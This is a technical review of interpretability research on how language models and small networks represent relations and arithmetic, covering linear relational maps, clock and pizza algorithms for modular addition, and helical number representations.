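The edits changed GPT-J's answer to the intended one 81% of the time on average, with rates of 99% for capitals and 31% for chief executives. For nearly every relation, this rate was higher than the map's faithfulness, perhaps because the model's later layers complete the computation after an edit, whereas the map has to produce the final vector alone. The successful edits show that the maps identify directions that affect the model's answers. However, each pair of answers needs its own edit, so changing trumpet to guitar takes a different edit from changing trumpet to piano, and none of these edits is a direction for "plays the instrument".

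The map may also describe only part of the operation. The method did much worse when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's vector before the first layer. The early layers evidently add facts about Miles Davis to the vector for his name, and the map reads out one of them. The map doesn't cover the step that adds these facts, which may be highly nonlinear.

They illustrated the division with prompts designed to mislead the model, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J ranked the right answer first on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When the map was applied to the subject's vector in the same prompts, it ranked the right answer first on 54%. The vector for "England" often contained enough information to recover "London" even though the model was about to output "Oslo". In those cases the map recovers a fact stored with the subject rather than the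 computation that produced the model's answer.

### Word forms without the added vector

Xia and Kalita tested the two parts of an affine map separately on the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. They wrote a prompt for every relation, then compared the full map βWs + b with the matrix alone, Ws, and with two versions that only add a vector to s.

In GPT-J, the matrix alone had a faithfulness of 90% on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, and the full map had 95%. On the other relations, the matrix alone had 40% and the full map 61%. Neither additive version could reproduce the word forms. The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several layers. Xia and Kalita did no editing experiments, but they checked whether the map simply repeats the original word and found that it ranked the correct form above the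 bare stem.

This is nearly the opposite of the result for word vectors, where offsets worked best on inflections. Here an offset fails on inflections, while a matrix almost suffices. The results are compatible because they concern different displacements. Fournier and colleagues measured the offset from "cat" to "cats" among stored word vectors. Xia and Kalita measured how a model gets from its intermediate vector for "cat" to the output vector that predicts "cats". The first displacement can be nearly the same for every noun even if the second isn't.

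Adding a vector does help with other kinds of relation. Xia and Kalita asked Llama-7b for the colours of things in several languages. The matrix alone scored 19%, an added vector alone 45%, and the full map, which combines them, 70%. Colours have few possible answers, so a vector that makes colour words more likely is enough to get many of them right. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%.

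### Relations or shared properties?

Many of the maps that decode one relation also work for others, which would not be expected if each relation were a distinct operation inside the model. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying every map to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several pairs of different relations scored above 70%. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a character trait overlapped in this way, as did the maps for the country of a city and the country of a dish.

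They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country" or "gender", rather than specific relations. The property that relations share can be shallow. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

The maps were also highly redundant. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, which builds every matrix from the same small set of parts. The network projects the subject's vector onto a few dimensions, applies a small matrix, and expands the result back to full size. The small matrix is a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, and only the weights depend on the relation. With 100 dimensions for subjects, 100 for objects and 8 for relations, the network contains about 930,000 numbers.

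Networks with fewer than a million parameters decoded more answers correctly than the separate matrices estimated from derivatives, which averaged 41%. This comparison favours the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct answers, while the derivative method uses eight examples per relation. The gains on new subjects were much smaller. On an extended set of 79 relations, the networks got 42% right, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. The networks generalised to new relations only if these were similar in meaning to the training relations. One small set of directions can therefore serve many relations, but much of the accuracy on the training data may come from memorisation.

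If the maps extract properties from the subject's vector, how well a map works should depend on what that vector contains. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tried to predict a map's faithfulness from the subject alone. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and computed derivatives as before, but averaged them over other entities of the same type, such as other countries. To isolate what is distinctive about the subject, they subtracted the vectors of those other entities from its vector, then multiplied the result by the average matrix. Decoding the product gives a ranked list of words associated with the subject. They predicted how faithful a relation's map would be from how high the model's answer ranks in that list.

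Across 28 relations in the model OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation between this score and faithfulness was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both rank the relations in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Rohweder and colleagues controlled for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's first token is. The score uses no information about the relation apart from the model's answers. On this view, a map from a country to its capital works because "Paris" is one of the things "France" evokes, and a map from a person to their father fails because the person's name usually doesn't evoke the father's.

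The exact figure deserves some caution. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In three of the seven models, decoding the subject's vector with the output layer predicted faithfulness better than the score did, clearly in Qwen3-8B, slightly in GPT-J and barely in Mistral 7B. The score is also inaccurate at the extremes. Guessing the gender of a first name works better than predicted, because there are only two possible answers. Maps from a person to their mother or father, or from a company to its chief executive, work worse than predicted.

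Rohweder and colleagues also swapped parts between maps. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and built one map to the capital and another to the largest city. The capital map produced 12 correct capitals. They then replaced its subject term, βWs, with the one from the largest-city map and kept its fixed vector b. This hybrid also produced 12 correct capitals, while the fixed vector alone produced none. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. In a similar test with 24 athletes, swapping the subject terms of the "which sport?" and "which position?" maps changed the number of correct answers by no more than two.

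In these cases, the fixed vector determined which relation the map computed, and the matrix supplied facts about the subject that could be used for either relation. This is a small test on closely related pairs, but it fits the results from Xia and Kalita, where dropping b reduced performance far more on facts than on word forms. Adding a vector can switch the relation from "capital" to "largest city", much as a function vector (one that makes a network perform a particular task) does. But this works only when the vector is added to a transformed version of the subject, not to the subject itself.

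### Rotations and subspaces for whole sentences

The same question applies to changes to whole sentences, such as negation. Many sentence embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, produce vectors of length one, so all sentences lie on a sphere. Adding a fixed vector would move most of them off it. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2026) propose a method that stays on the sphere. For each pair of sentences, such as a neutral sentence and its negation, they rotate the sphere so that the neutral sentence lands on a fixed reference point. They record the direction and distance from that point to the negated sentence, and average these steps over all pairs. To predict the negation of a new sentence, they rotate the average step back to that sentence and follow it along the surface. The step has the same length everywhere, but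 its direction in the original space depends on the starting sentence.

They tested negation, conditionality ("if …") and politeness in seven languages and three embedding models, using 1,000 generated pairs for each change in each language. They scored each prediction by the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors. The average scores were 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness, including cases where they learned the step in one language and applied it in another.

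A cosine of 0.79 sounds high, but a sentence and its negation share most of their words and probably have similar vectors to begin with. What counts is whether the method beats simpler ones, and it doesn't clearly do so. Freenor and Alvarez compared it with a mean difference adapted to the sphere, which is the nearest equivalent of a constant shift:

| Method | Grammatical pairs (BLiMP) | Pairs differing in meaning (SICK) | Transfer between languages |
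|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, step, rotate back | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference on the sphere | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One rotation for all sentences | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

They interpret the results as support for methods that respect the curved surface over linear ones. But the method in the last row, which did badly, applies a single rotation to every sentence. A rotation keeps every vector on the sphere, so this method respects the curved surface too. The table gives no reason to think rotations describe these changes better than shifts do. If anything, it suggests that something close to a shift works about as well as the more elaborate method.

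Embedding models only produce a vector, so these tests can't show whether a model uses the step to reach an answer. Aljaafari and colleagues could check this because they worked with language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. They studied six operations, including negation and replacing a word with its antonym. After they projected displacements onto the operations' subspaces, a linear classifier could identify, with 84.8% to 99% accuracy at the best layers, which operation had produced a displacement. But telling the operations apart requires only that their displacements differ from one another on the whole, so each operation's displacements can still vary widely.

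The steering experiments are a more direct test. Aljaafari and colleagues added a multiple of an operation's direction to the residual stream for the original sentence and counted how often the model's judgement changed to the one the operation should produce. They also subtracted the direction from the altered sentence's representation, which should restore the original judgement. They tried two choices of direction: the average displacement and the top direction from the singular value decomposition (SVD).

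If each operation were a constant shift, the average displacement would be the right vector both to add and to subtract. In Phi-3-mini, it did better than the SVD direction both when added and when subtracted. In Qwen3-1.7B, it did better by an average of 16 percentage points when added but worse by 34 points when subtracted. It did worse on all six operations when subtracted. Over the three models that responded to steering, the average displacement did better by 7 points, which was not statistically significant. These effects came from large interventions and shrank considerably at lower steering strengths.

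Some directions also produced the effects of other operations. Adding the direction for making a term more specific to sentences from the antonym set produced the antonym's judgement 11 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Most of these cross-effects were much weaker. Replacing a specific term with a general one, the operation with the most distinctive subspace, interfered with the others by less than 11 points, but so did negation, whose subspace was hardly distinctive.

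## Do differently built networks trained on addition learn the same thing?

In modular addition, sums wrap around as on a clock (10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12). Researchers can write down its exact rule and list every input, which nobody can do for relations such as negation. With a modulus of 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run a small network on all of them. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so any order among its representations must come from training.

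As on the circle of ten integers, a constant shift explains none of the change, and here that holds whatever the network learns. Adding 3 to each of the 113 numbers only reorders them, so the displacements add up to zero. The displacements could still all lie along a single direction if the step size is free to vary. If the numbers lay in order on a line, adding 3 would move 110 of them up three places and the other three down 110 places. Researchers have examined several kinds of network to find out whether training produces a line or something else.

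### Addition on a circle is a product

What they usually find is a set of circles. On each circle, the number n has the coordinates

(cos(wn), sin(wn)), where w = 2πk/p.

Here p is the modulus and k is the frequency, a whole number. Counting from 0 to p goes round the circle k times. On a clock face, p is 12 and k is 1. If k were 5, consecutive numbers would be five places apart.

To add b, one rotates the point for a by the angle wb. A rotation is linear, so it is enough to know what it does to the two axes. It takes (1, 0) to (cos(wb), sin(wb)) and (0, 1) to (−sin(wb), cos(wb)). The point for a is cos(wa) times the first axis plus sin(wa) times the second, so after the rotation it is the same combination of the two rotated axes. But the rotated point is also the point at the angle w(a + b). Comparing coordinates gives

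cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

On a clock with each number n at 30n degrees, 10 has the coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1). The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is one o'clock.

Every term multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. If b is always 3, its coordinates are constants, so a fixed matrix can carry out the rotation. A network that adds any two numbers must multiply their representations together, which neither a shift nor a fixed matrix can do.

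Once the network has the point for a + b, it projects that point onto the point for each candidate c, which gives the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores highest, but with only one circle the margin can be tiny. With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Adding circles with different frequencies widens the margin, because neighbours on one circle are far apart on another. With the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the scores for the right answer add up to 5, and those for the next number up add up to about −2.

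### What happens when a network only adds the points

Suppose a network skips the multiplication and simply adds the points for a and b. The sum is

2cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of the summed vector depends on a + b, but it is half the angle for that sum. The vector's length depends on a − b, which has nothing to do with the answer. On the clock, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both give a vector at 15 degrees, with lengths of 1.93 and 0.52. The pair 6 and 7 also adds up to 1, but its vector points the opposite way, at 195 degrees. The vectors for all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, on either side of the centre.

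To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the vector is on and ignore the side. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Taking them doubles the half angle and makes opposite vectors equal. An MLP layer can do this with the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, known as ReLU, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The result is approximately

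|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))).

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the "pizza" because the lines cut the disc into slices. They named the method that multiplies the coordinates the "clock". The pizza method fails on a circle when a and b are opposite each other, because the first factor is then zero. On a clock face, for example, adding the vectors for 3 and 9 gives the zero vector, and so does adding those for 2 and 8, although the answers are 12 and 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give a weak signal, so the network needs other circles on which those pairs lie closer together.

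In the pizza algorithm, a network adds a fixed vector without that vector alone performing the operation. To add 3 to a, the network adds the point for 3, which is the same vector for every a, to the point for a. The sum becomes the network's representation of a + 3 only after the nonlinear step.

### Transformers with trained and with constant attention

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of a trained network, which used the clock method, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs. It got nearly all the others right only after around 10,000 passes through the data, so its final method had to be more than a lookup table.

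Its number vectors contained the five frequencies mentioned above. The matrix that turns MLP activations into scores for the 113 answers can be approximated with an error below 0.55% using only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along these directions, the MLP activations followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the network's loss (its penalty for giving the right answer too little probability) fell by half. Removing the ten raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than random guessing. This network therefore represents the result of the addition in five planes, one for each frequency, and needs them to answer correctly.

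Locating the multiplication is harder. An attention head can compute products because its attention weights depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing two transformers that add modulo 59. One has ordinary trained attention, and the other has constant attention weights, so its attention can only add its inputs together.

"The Clock and the Pizza" isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the scores for all answers with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. The score for the right answer also depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, while the trained-attention network got every sum right with three. The paper also tested whether a small change to a affects the scores in the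 same way as the same change to b. The effects must match if a network adds its inputs, but they can differ if it multiplies them, because the effect of changing a then depends on b. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with trained attention. As trained attention was gradually mixed in, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed more trained attention to switch.

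Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that these are two methods. They looked at the values that enter the MLP's ReLU, and modelled what each neuron receives as

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where the offsets φ₁ and φ₂ belong to the neuron. If the two offsets are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency jointly contain only the sum of the two circle points, which fills a disc in two dimensions. If the offsets are unrelated, the neurons keep the two circles apart. The representation is then a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and takes up four dimensions.

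The trained-attention transformer, the constant-attention transformer and an MLP that receives the sum of the two number vectors all had the disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance in each. Only an MLP that receives the two vectors side by side had the torus, with four dimensions each explaining about 25% of the variance. The two transformers were the ones that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published.

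To check that this result held beyond a few networks, the researchers trained 703 networks with one hidden layer and recorded which pair of numbers activates each neuron most. When the offsets are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b. With both kinds of attention, the pairs clustered around the diagonal. The distance between the two distributions, which would be 0 if they were identical, was 0.0237 or 0.0181, depending on the method used to locate the peak. The difference was still statistically significant, so the two designs are very similar but not identical. The researchers also trained networks with up to three layers, 100 times each, and counted the holes in the shapes, since a circle has one and a disc has none. In the three designs that add the vectors, the shape was mostly a disc in the first layer and either a disc or a circle in later layers.

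They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. This seems well supported for the input to the MLP. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, reached a similar result using a different method. They trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, as in "b = 17, b + 19". The vector entering the last MLP was almost exactly the sum of one vector for each operand. When they fed such sums straight into the MLP, it gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs. Linear probes could read the answer from the vector after the MLP but not before it. Although the attention was fully trained, it only gathered the operands, and the MLP did the arithmetic. This analysis covers a single training run.

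However, Zhong and colleagues measured how the final scores respond to the network's inputs, which depends on more than what the MLP receives. A network with trained attention can differ on this measure even if its MLP receives something close to a plain sum. For instance, the attention weights may vary with the operands and change how much of each goes into the sum.

### How ReLU turns a sum into a product

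Nanda and colleagues found products of sines and cosines in the MLP neurons of their network, which seems to contradict the finding that neurons receive only a sum. But they measured the neurons' outputs, and a nonlinear function can create products from a sum. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a single ReLU step is enough. In its construction, each neuron computes

ReLU(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))

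with random offsets, and passes the result to answer c with the weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the right answer has the highest score tends to 1.

We can rewrite the sum inside the ReLU as 2cos(x)cos(y), where x is half the difference between the two angles and y is half their sum. ReLU(z) equals half of z plus half of |z|, and the second part is |cos x| · |cos y|. Because the absolute value removes the sign, |cos y| repeats twice as often as cos y, so it contains the wave cos 2y, where 2y is the full sum of the angles, w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying this wave by the output weight and averaging over many neurons cancels the offsets and leaves a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)).

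The other factor, |cos x|, explains the difference between the disc and the torus. If the two offsets vary independently from neuron to neuron, this factor averages out to a constant, and every pair gets an equally strong signal. If the offsets are equal in every neuron, the factor remains |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs and causes the pizza's weak spot. An MLP that receives the numbers side by side can therefore avoid the weak spot with one circle, while a network that adds the vectors first needs several circles to cover it.

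A quite different design seems to divide the computation in a similar way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a transformer that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum. The study found sines and cosines of each operand in the attention layers, and products of those sines and cosines in the MLP layers.

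### MLPs and deeper networks

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to find a single explanation for how MLPs and transformers with one to four layers do modular addition. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that remainders for small divisors can identify a larger number. For example, if a sum modulo 15 leaves the remainder 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and 14 is the only number in both sets.

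This doesn't work directly for a prime modulus such as 59, which can't be split into smaller factors. But a neuron with a given frequency is active for numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, which gives a rough set of candidates. Neurons with another frequency are active for a different set, and the right answer is the number for which neurons of every frequency are active. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

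The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. They proved that m randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer from all others by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this requires 4 frequencies when n is 59 and 8 when n is 5,900, so a modulus a hundred times larger only doubles the number. In their trained networks, the count did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the modulus was prime or not.

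One exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable number vectors, which receives each number as a list with a single 1 in it. It uses every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding either trainable vectors or a second hidden layer reduces this to a few, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

MLPs and transformers also differed with depth. In both, each first-layer neuron received the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. In MLPs, this description worked well enough at every depth that replacing the neurons with it left accuracy at 100%. In transformers, it failed in layers after the first, where many neurons already contained waves in a + b.

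The account covers both the clock and pizza algorithms because it counts two networks as running the same algorithm if they produce the same candidate sets, even by different means. It supports the claim that networks divide the problem up by frequency, but it is too general to explain how they carry out the addition within each frequency.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single state vector, so it has no attention to combine the operands. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one with a 256-entry state on addition modulo 113, and the trained network used six frequencies. Accuracy stayed at 100% only if the matrices for reading a number, passing it to the state and producing the answer each kept at least 12 singular directions, two for each frequency. The matrix that updates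 the state from one token to the next needed 32. In other training runs, the network used six to eight frequencies, and the first three matrices always needed twice as many directions as there were frequencies.

The projections of the final state matched combinations of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with relative errors of 0.3% to 1.7%. Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output matrix. Taking out any single one left accuracy at 99.4% or more. Taking out several together was a different matter:

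| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.9% (chance) |

This network has more circles than it needs, so an experiment that removes only one could wrongly suggest that the circles don't matter.

A researcher's blog post from 2025 describes recurrent networks that learned ordinary addition of three-digit numbers, digit by digit with carrying, in bases from 3 to 10. They solved six-digit sums almost perfectly too. In base 10, a helix explained 88% of the variance in the digits' vectors. In most bases, a helix fitted better with the digits in their normal order than with them shuffled. A helix would suit this task because the digit to write down wraps around after 9 and the carry depends on the size of the sum. But each helix was fitted to at most ten points, and the post includes no test of whether the networks use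 it. The author presents the study as preliminary.

### Layers with multiplication built in

If addition on a circle requires products, it should be easier for a network that can multiply directly. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums, one from each operand, and multiplies them entry by entry. SwiGLU, which many current language models use in their MLP layers, also multiplies two sets of weighted sums, but it computes both from the same input and passes one through a smooth nonlinear function before multiplying.

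The only comparison of bilinear and SwiGLU networks with ReLU networks discussed here comes from an informal forum post, which the forum's automatic filter rejected under a rule against text written with heavy use of a language model. Its author trained one small network of each kind on arithmetic modulo 97, and all three learned addition almost perfectly. For each answer, the author split the table of scores for all pairs of numbers into waves of different frequencies and used entropy to measure how evenly the table's strength was spread over them. An ideal table, with a 1 for each right pair and a 0 elsewhere, uses all 97 frequencies equally and has an entropy of ln 97, or 4.57. The entropy was 4.33 for the bilinear network, 2.87 for SwiGLU and 0.37 for ReLU.

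The post calls the bilinear network cleaner because it is closest to the ideal table. But the ReLU network has the solution familiar from earlier studies, since its strength was concentrated in five to seven frequencies. If the numbers are right, building multiplication into the network led to a less compact solution.

For multiplication modulo 97, the post reports that the bilinear network learned a "low-rank operator". About 25 singular directions held 90% of the strength of its score tables. For the ReLU network, the post gives both "roughly twice as many" and more than 90. The difference probably comes from the networks' design. The number vectors had 32 entries, and a bilinear network's score for a given answer is a weighted sum of products of those entries, so its table can't have a rank above 32, whatever task it learns. A ReLU network has no such limit. The table's rank also doesn't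 show whether multiplying by 3 moves representations along one direction, because the table describes the network's outputs for all pairs of numbers.

The post also states that wave analysis doesn't help with multiplication, but Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that it does for a transformer. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. To multiply 2 = 3² by 6 = 3³, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵ = 5, which equals 12 modulo 7. Multiplication is therefore modular addition of the exponents. Earlier work on transformers found that multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen attributes this to the order in which the researchers listed the numbers. When the numbers are listed by exponent, the same few frequencies appear as in addition.

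### Adding vectors in a digit classifier

All these networks had to do arithmetic. Another informal forum post instead tested adding vectors in a simple network that recognises handwritten digits. Its author subtracted the network's activations for one digit from those for another, such as a 1 from a 3, and added the difference to the activations for other images. If the difference were a general "1 to 3" shift, adding it should turn 1s into 3s and perhaps leave other digits unchanged.

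In a plain network with two hidden layers, the average loss rose from 0.089 to 7.4, while guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. The author expected the additions to work in a network with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output as transformers do, but the loss rose almost as much, from 0.086 to 6.31.

This may not be a failure. As a commenter pointed out, a vector that turns 1s into 3s also raises the loss on 1s, because the loss is still calculated with "1" as the right answer. The plots seemed to show probability moving from the first digit to the second as intended. However, the vectors had side effects. For example, the "1 to 3" vector made the network much more likely to classify a 4 as a 9. Turning one digit into another changes its category rather than adding to it, so the test provides little evidence about arithmetic in networks of either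 design.

### Shared circles and remaining gaps

Transformers, MLPs and recurrent networks trained on modular addition mostly end up with a few frequencies, each of which places the numbers on a circle in a plane. If the five circles in the network of Nanda and colleagues have the same radius and lie at right angles to one another, adding 1 moves the numbers in five planes at once. The best single direction then explains only 14% of the total squared change, while all ten directions together explain 100%.

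| Network | Frequencies | Evidence that the network uses them |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, modulo 113 | 5 | Removing their directions ruins the answers |
| Constant-attention transformer, modulo 59 | 3 main ones | Three circles alone give 91% accuracy |
| MLP with trainable number vectors | A few, growing with the logarithm of the modulus | Replacing neurons with waves keeps accuracy |
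| One-layer MLP without them | About half the modulus | Theory and trained networks agree |
| Recurrent network, modulo 113 | 6 to 8 | Removing all of them reduces accuracy to chance |
| ReLU, SwiGLU and bilinear layers, modulo 97 | 5 to 7 for ReLU, more for the others | None (forum post) |

The frequencies, the number of circles and the way the network combines the operands all differ from one training run to the next. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and about 6% to 12% of deeper ones, had number vectors that passed their test for circles. Some of the others placed the numbers roughly along a line, the only arrangement in which a single direction could describe addition. The test was strict, though, because it required each of the four directions of greatest variance to be almost a pure wave. A network that used only circles would still fail if its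 main directions mixed two frequencies. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of the networks that failed for later work.

The forum post is the only evidence for SwiGLU, the most relevant design for current language models. The recurrent networks were of the simplest kind, and it is unclear whether newer recurrent designs such as Mamba would learn the same circles. The larger gap is that only the blog post on digits tested ordinary addition. Modular addition wraps around, unlike ordinary addition, so circles suit it whatever the architecture. The agreement between designs may therefore owe more to the task than to any general tendency of neural networks.

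## Is adding a number a shift along a direction in language models?

Language models learn from ordinary text, in which 99 + 1 is 100 and not 0. A straight line would suit this kind of addition, and adding 3 would be the same shift for every number. Language models do store numbers along such a line, but it is too imprecise for exact sums, and they also store numbers on circles.

### The line

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98% of the 10,000 possible sums right. Each of these numbers is one token in all three models, so it has a single representation. In GPT-J, after the first layer, a number's position along the direction in which these representations vary most tracks its size almost perfectly from 0 to 99. This position jumps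 suddenly at 100, so GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently.

To test whether a model could add along such a line, they fitted one to the representations in the 50 directions of greatest variance. They then added the points for two numbers and checked whether the result was nearest to the point for the right answer. For answers below 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. The line had an R² of 0.997, but for numbers from 0 to 99 that corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is larger than the gap of 1 between neighbouring numbers.

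The models' mistakes don't look like noise on a line either, which would mostly produce answers off by 1 or 2. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025), most of Llama 3 8B's errors on sums of seven numbers were multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one.

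### Circles for digits

This pattern suggests that models store the digits separately. Levy and Geva tested this by training a probe for each digit position to map a number's representation to one of ten points on a circle. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. Mistral splits numbers into single digits, but Llama has one token for each number up to 999, so tokenization doesn't explain why Llama would separate the digits.

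When the researchers wrote the numbers in bases from 2 to 14 other than base 10 and trained new probes, only base 5 had an accuracy above 20% (67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral). A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, was right less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva then changed a digit to see whether Llama uses the circles. Reversing the sign of both coordinates moves a point to the opposite side of the ten-position circle, which is equivalent to adding 5 to the digit. For the prompt "375 + 0 =", doing this to the tens digit should change the answer to 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and roughly half of its answers were within about one step of the intended value in the changed digit. Moving the representation along a line towards the intended number worked less than 1% of the time. The circles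 therefore affect the answer, but most edits failed to produce the exact number. They suggest that the model may also store numbers in other ways, or that some information moves to the end of the prompt before layer 3, where they intervened.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one formula. For a number a,

helix(a) = a·c + Σ [cos(2πa/T)·p_T + sin(2πa/T)·q_T],

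where the sum runs over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and regression supplies the vectors c, p_T and q_T. Each circle goes round once every T numbers. For example, 17 and 27 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but differ on the line and on the circle with period 100. The circle with period 2 is really just an axis with the even numbers at one end and the odd numbers at the other.

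The digit circles and the helix overlap because the helix's circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and a probe can also read the tens digit from its circle with period 100, which turns by 36 degrees for every ten numbers. However, 40 and 49 have the same position on the tens-digit circle but are 32 degrees apart on the helix's circle with period 100.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran them on a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the representation of a′ with a fitted point for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer to a + b. For comparison, they used the real representation of a, its nine directions of greatest variance, the circles without the line, and a polynomial in a. As shares of the effect of the real representation, the results for GPT-J at the best layer for each method were:

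| Task | Nine directions | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

The helix came closest to the real representation for addition and subtraction. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit. It didn't work when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any data at all. Removing the helix's directions damaged the model's sums about as much as removing the whole representation of a. For division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, the nine directions did better than the helix, so the representations contain something the formula doesn't capture.

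Leaving out the line reduced the effect on addition by only about 5%. But the circle with period 100 also tracks a number's size, because it goes round only once between 0 and 99, and one of its two axes points in a similar direction to the line. The small reduction therefore doesn't show that size hardly matters.

A helix for a + b described GPT-J's representation well at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. In some layers, this nine-term helix did better than the 27 directions of greatest variance. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they couldn't isolate this step. The helix for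 the sum had a weaker effect in Llama, perhaps because Llama's MLPs are SwiGLU layers, which include multiplication.

### Six months after August

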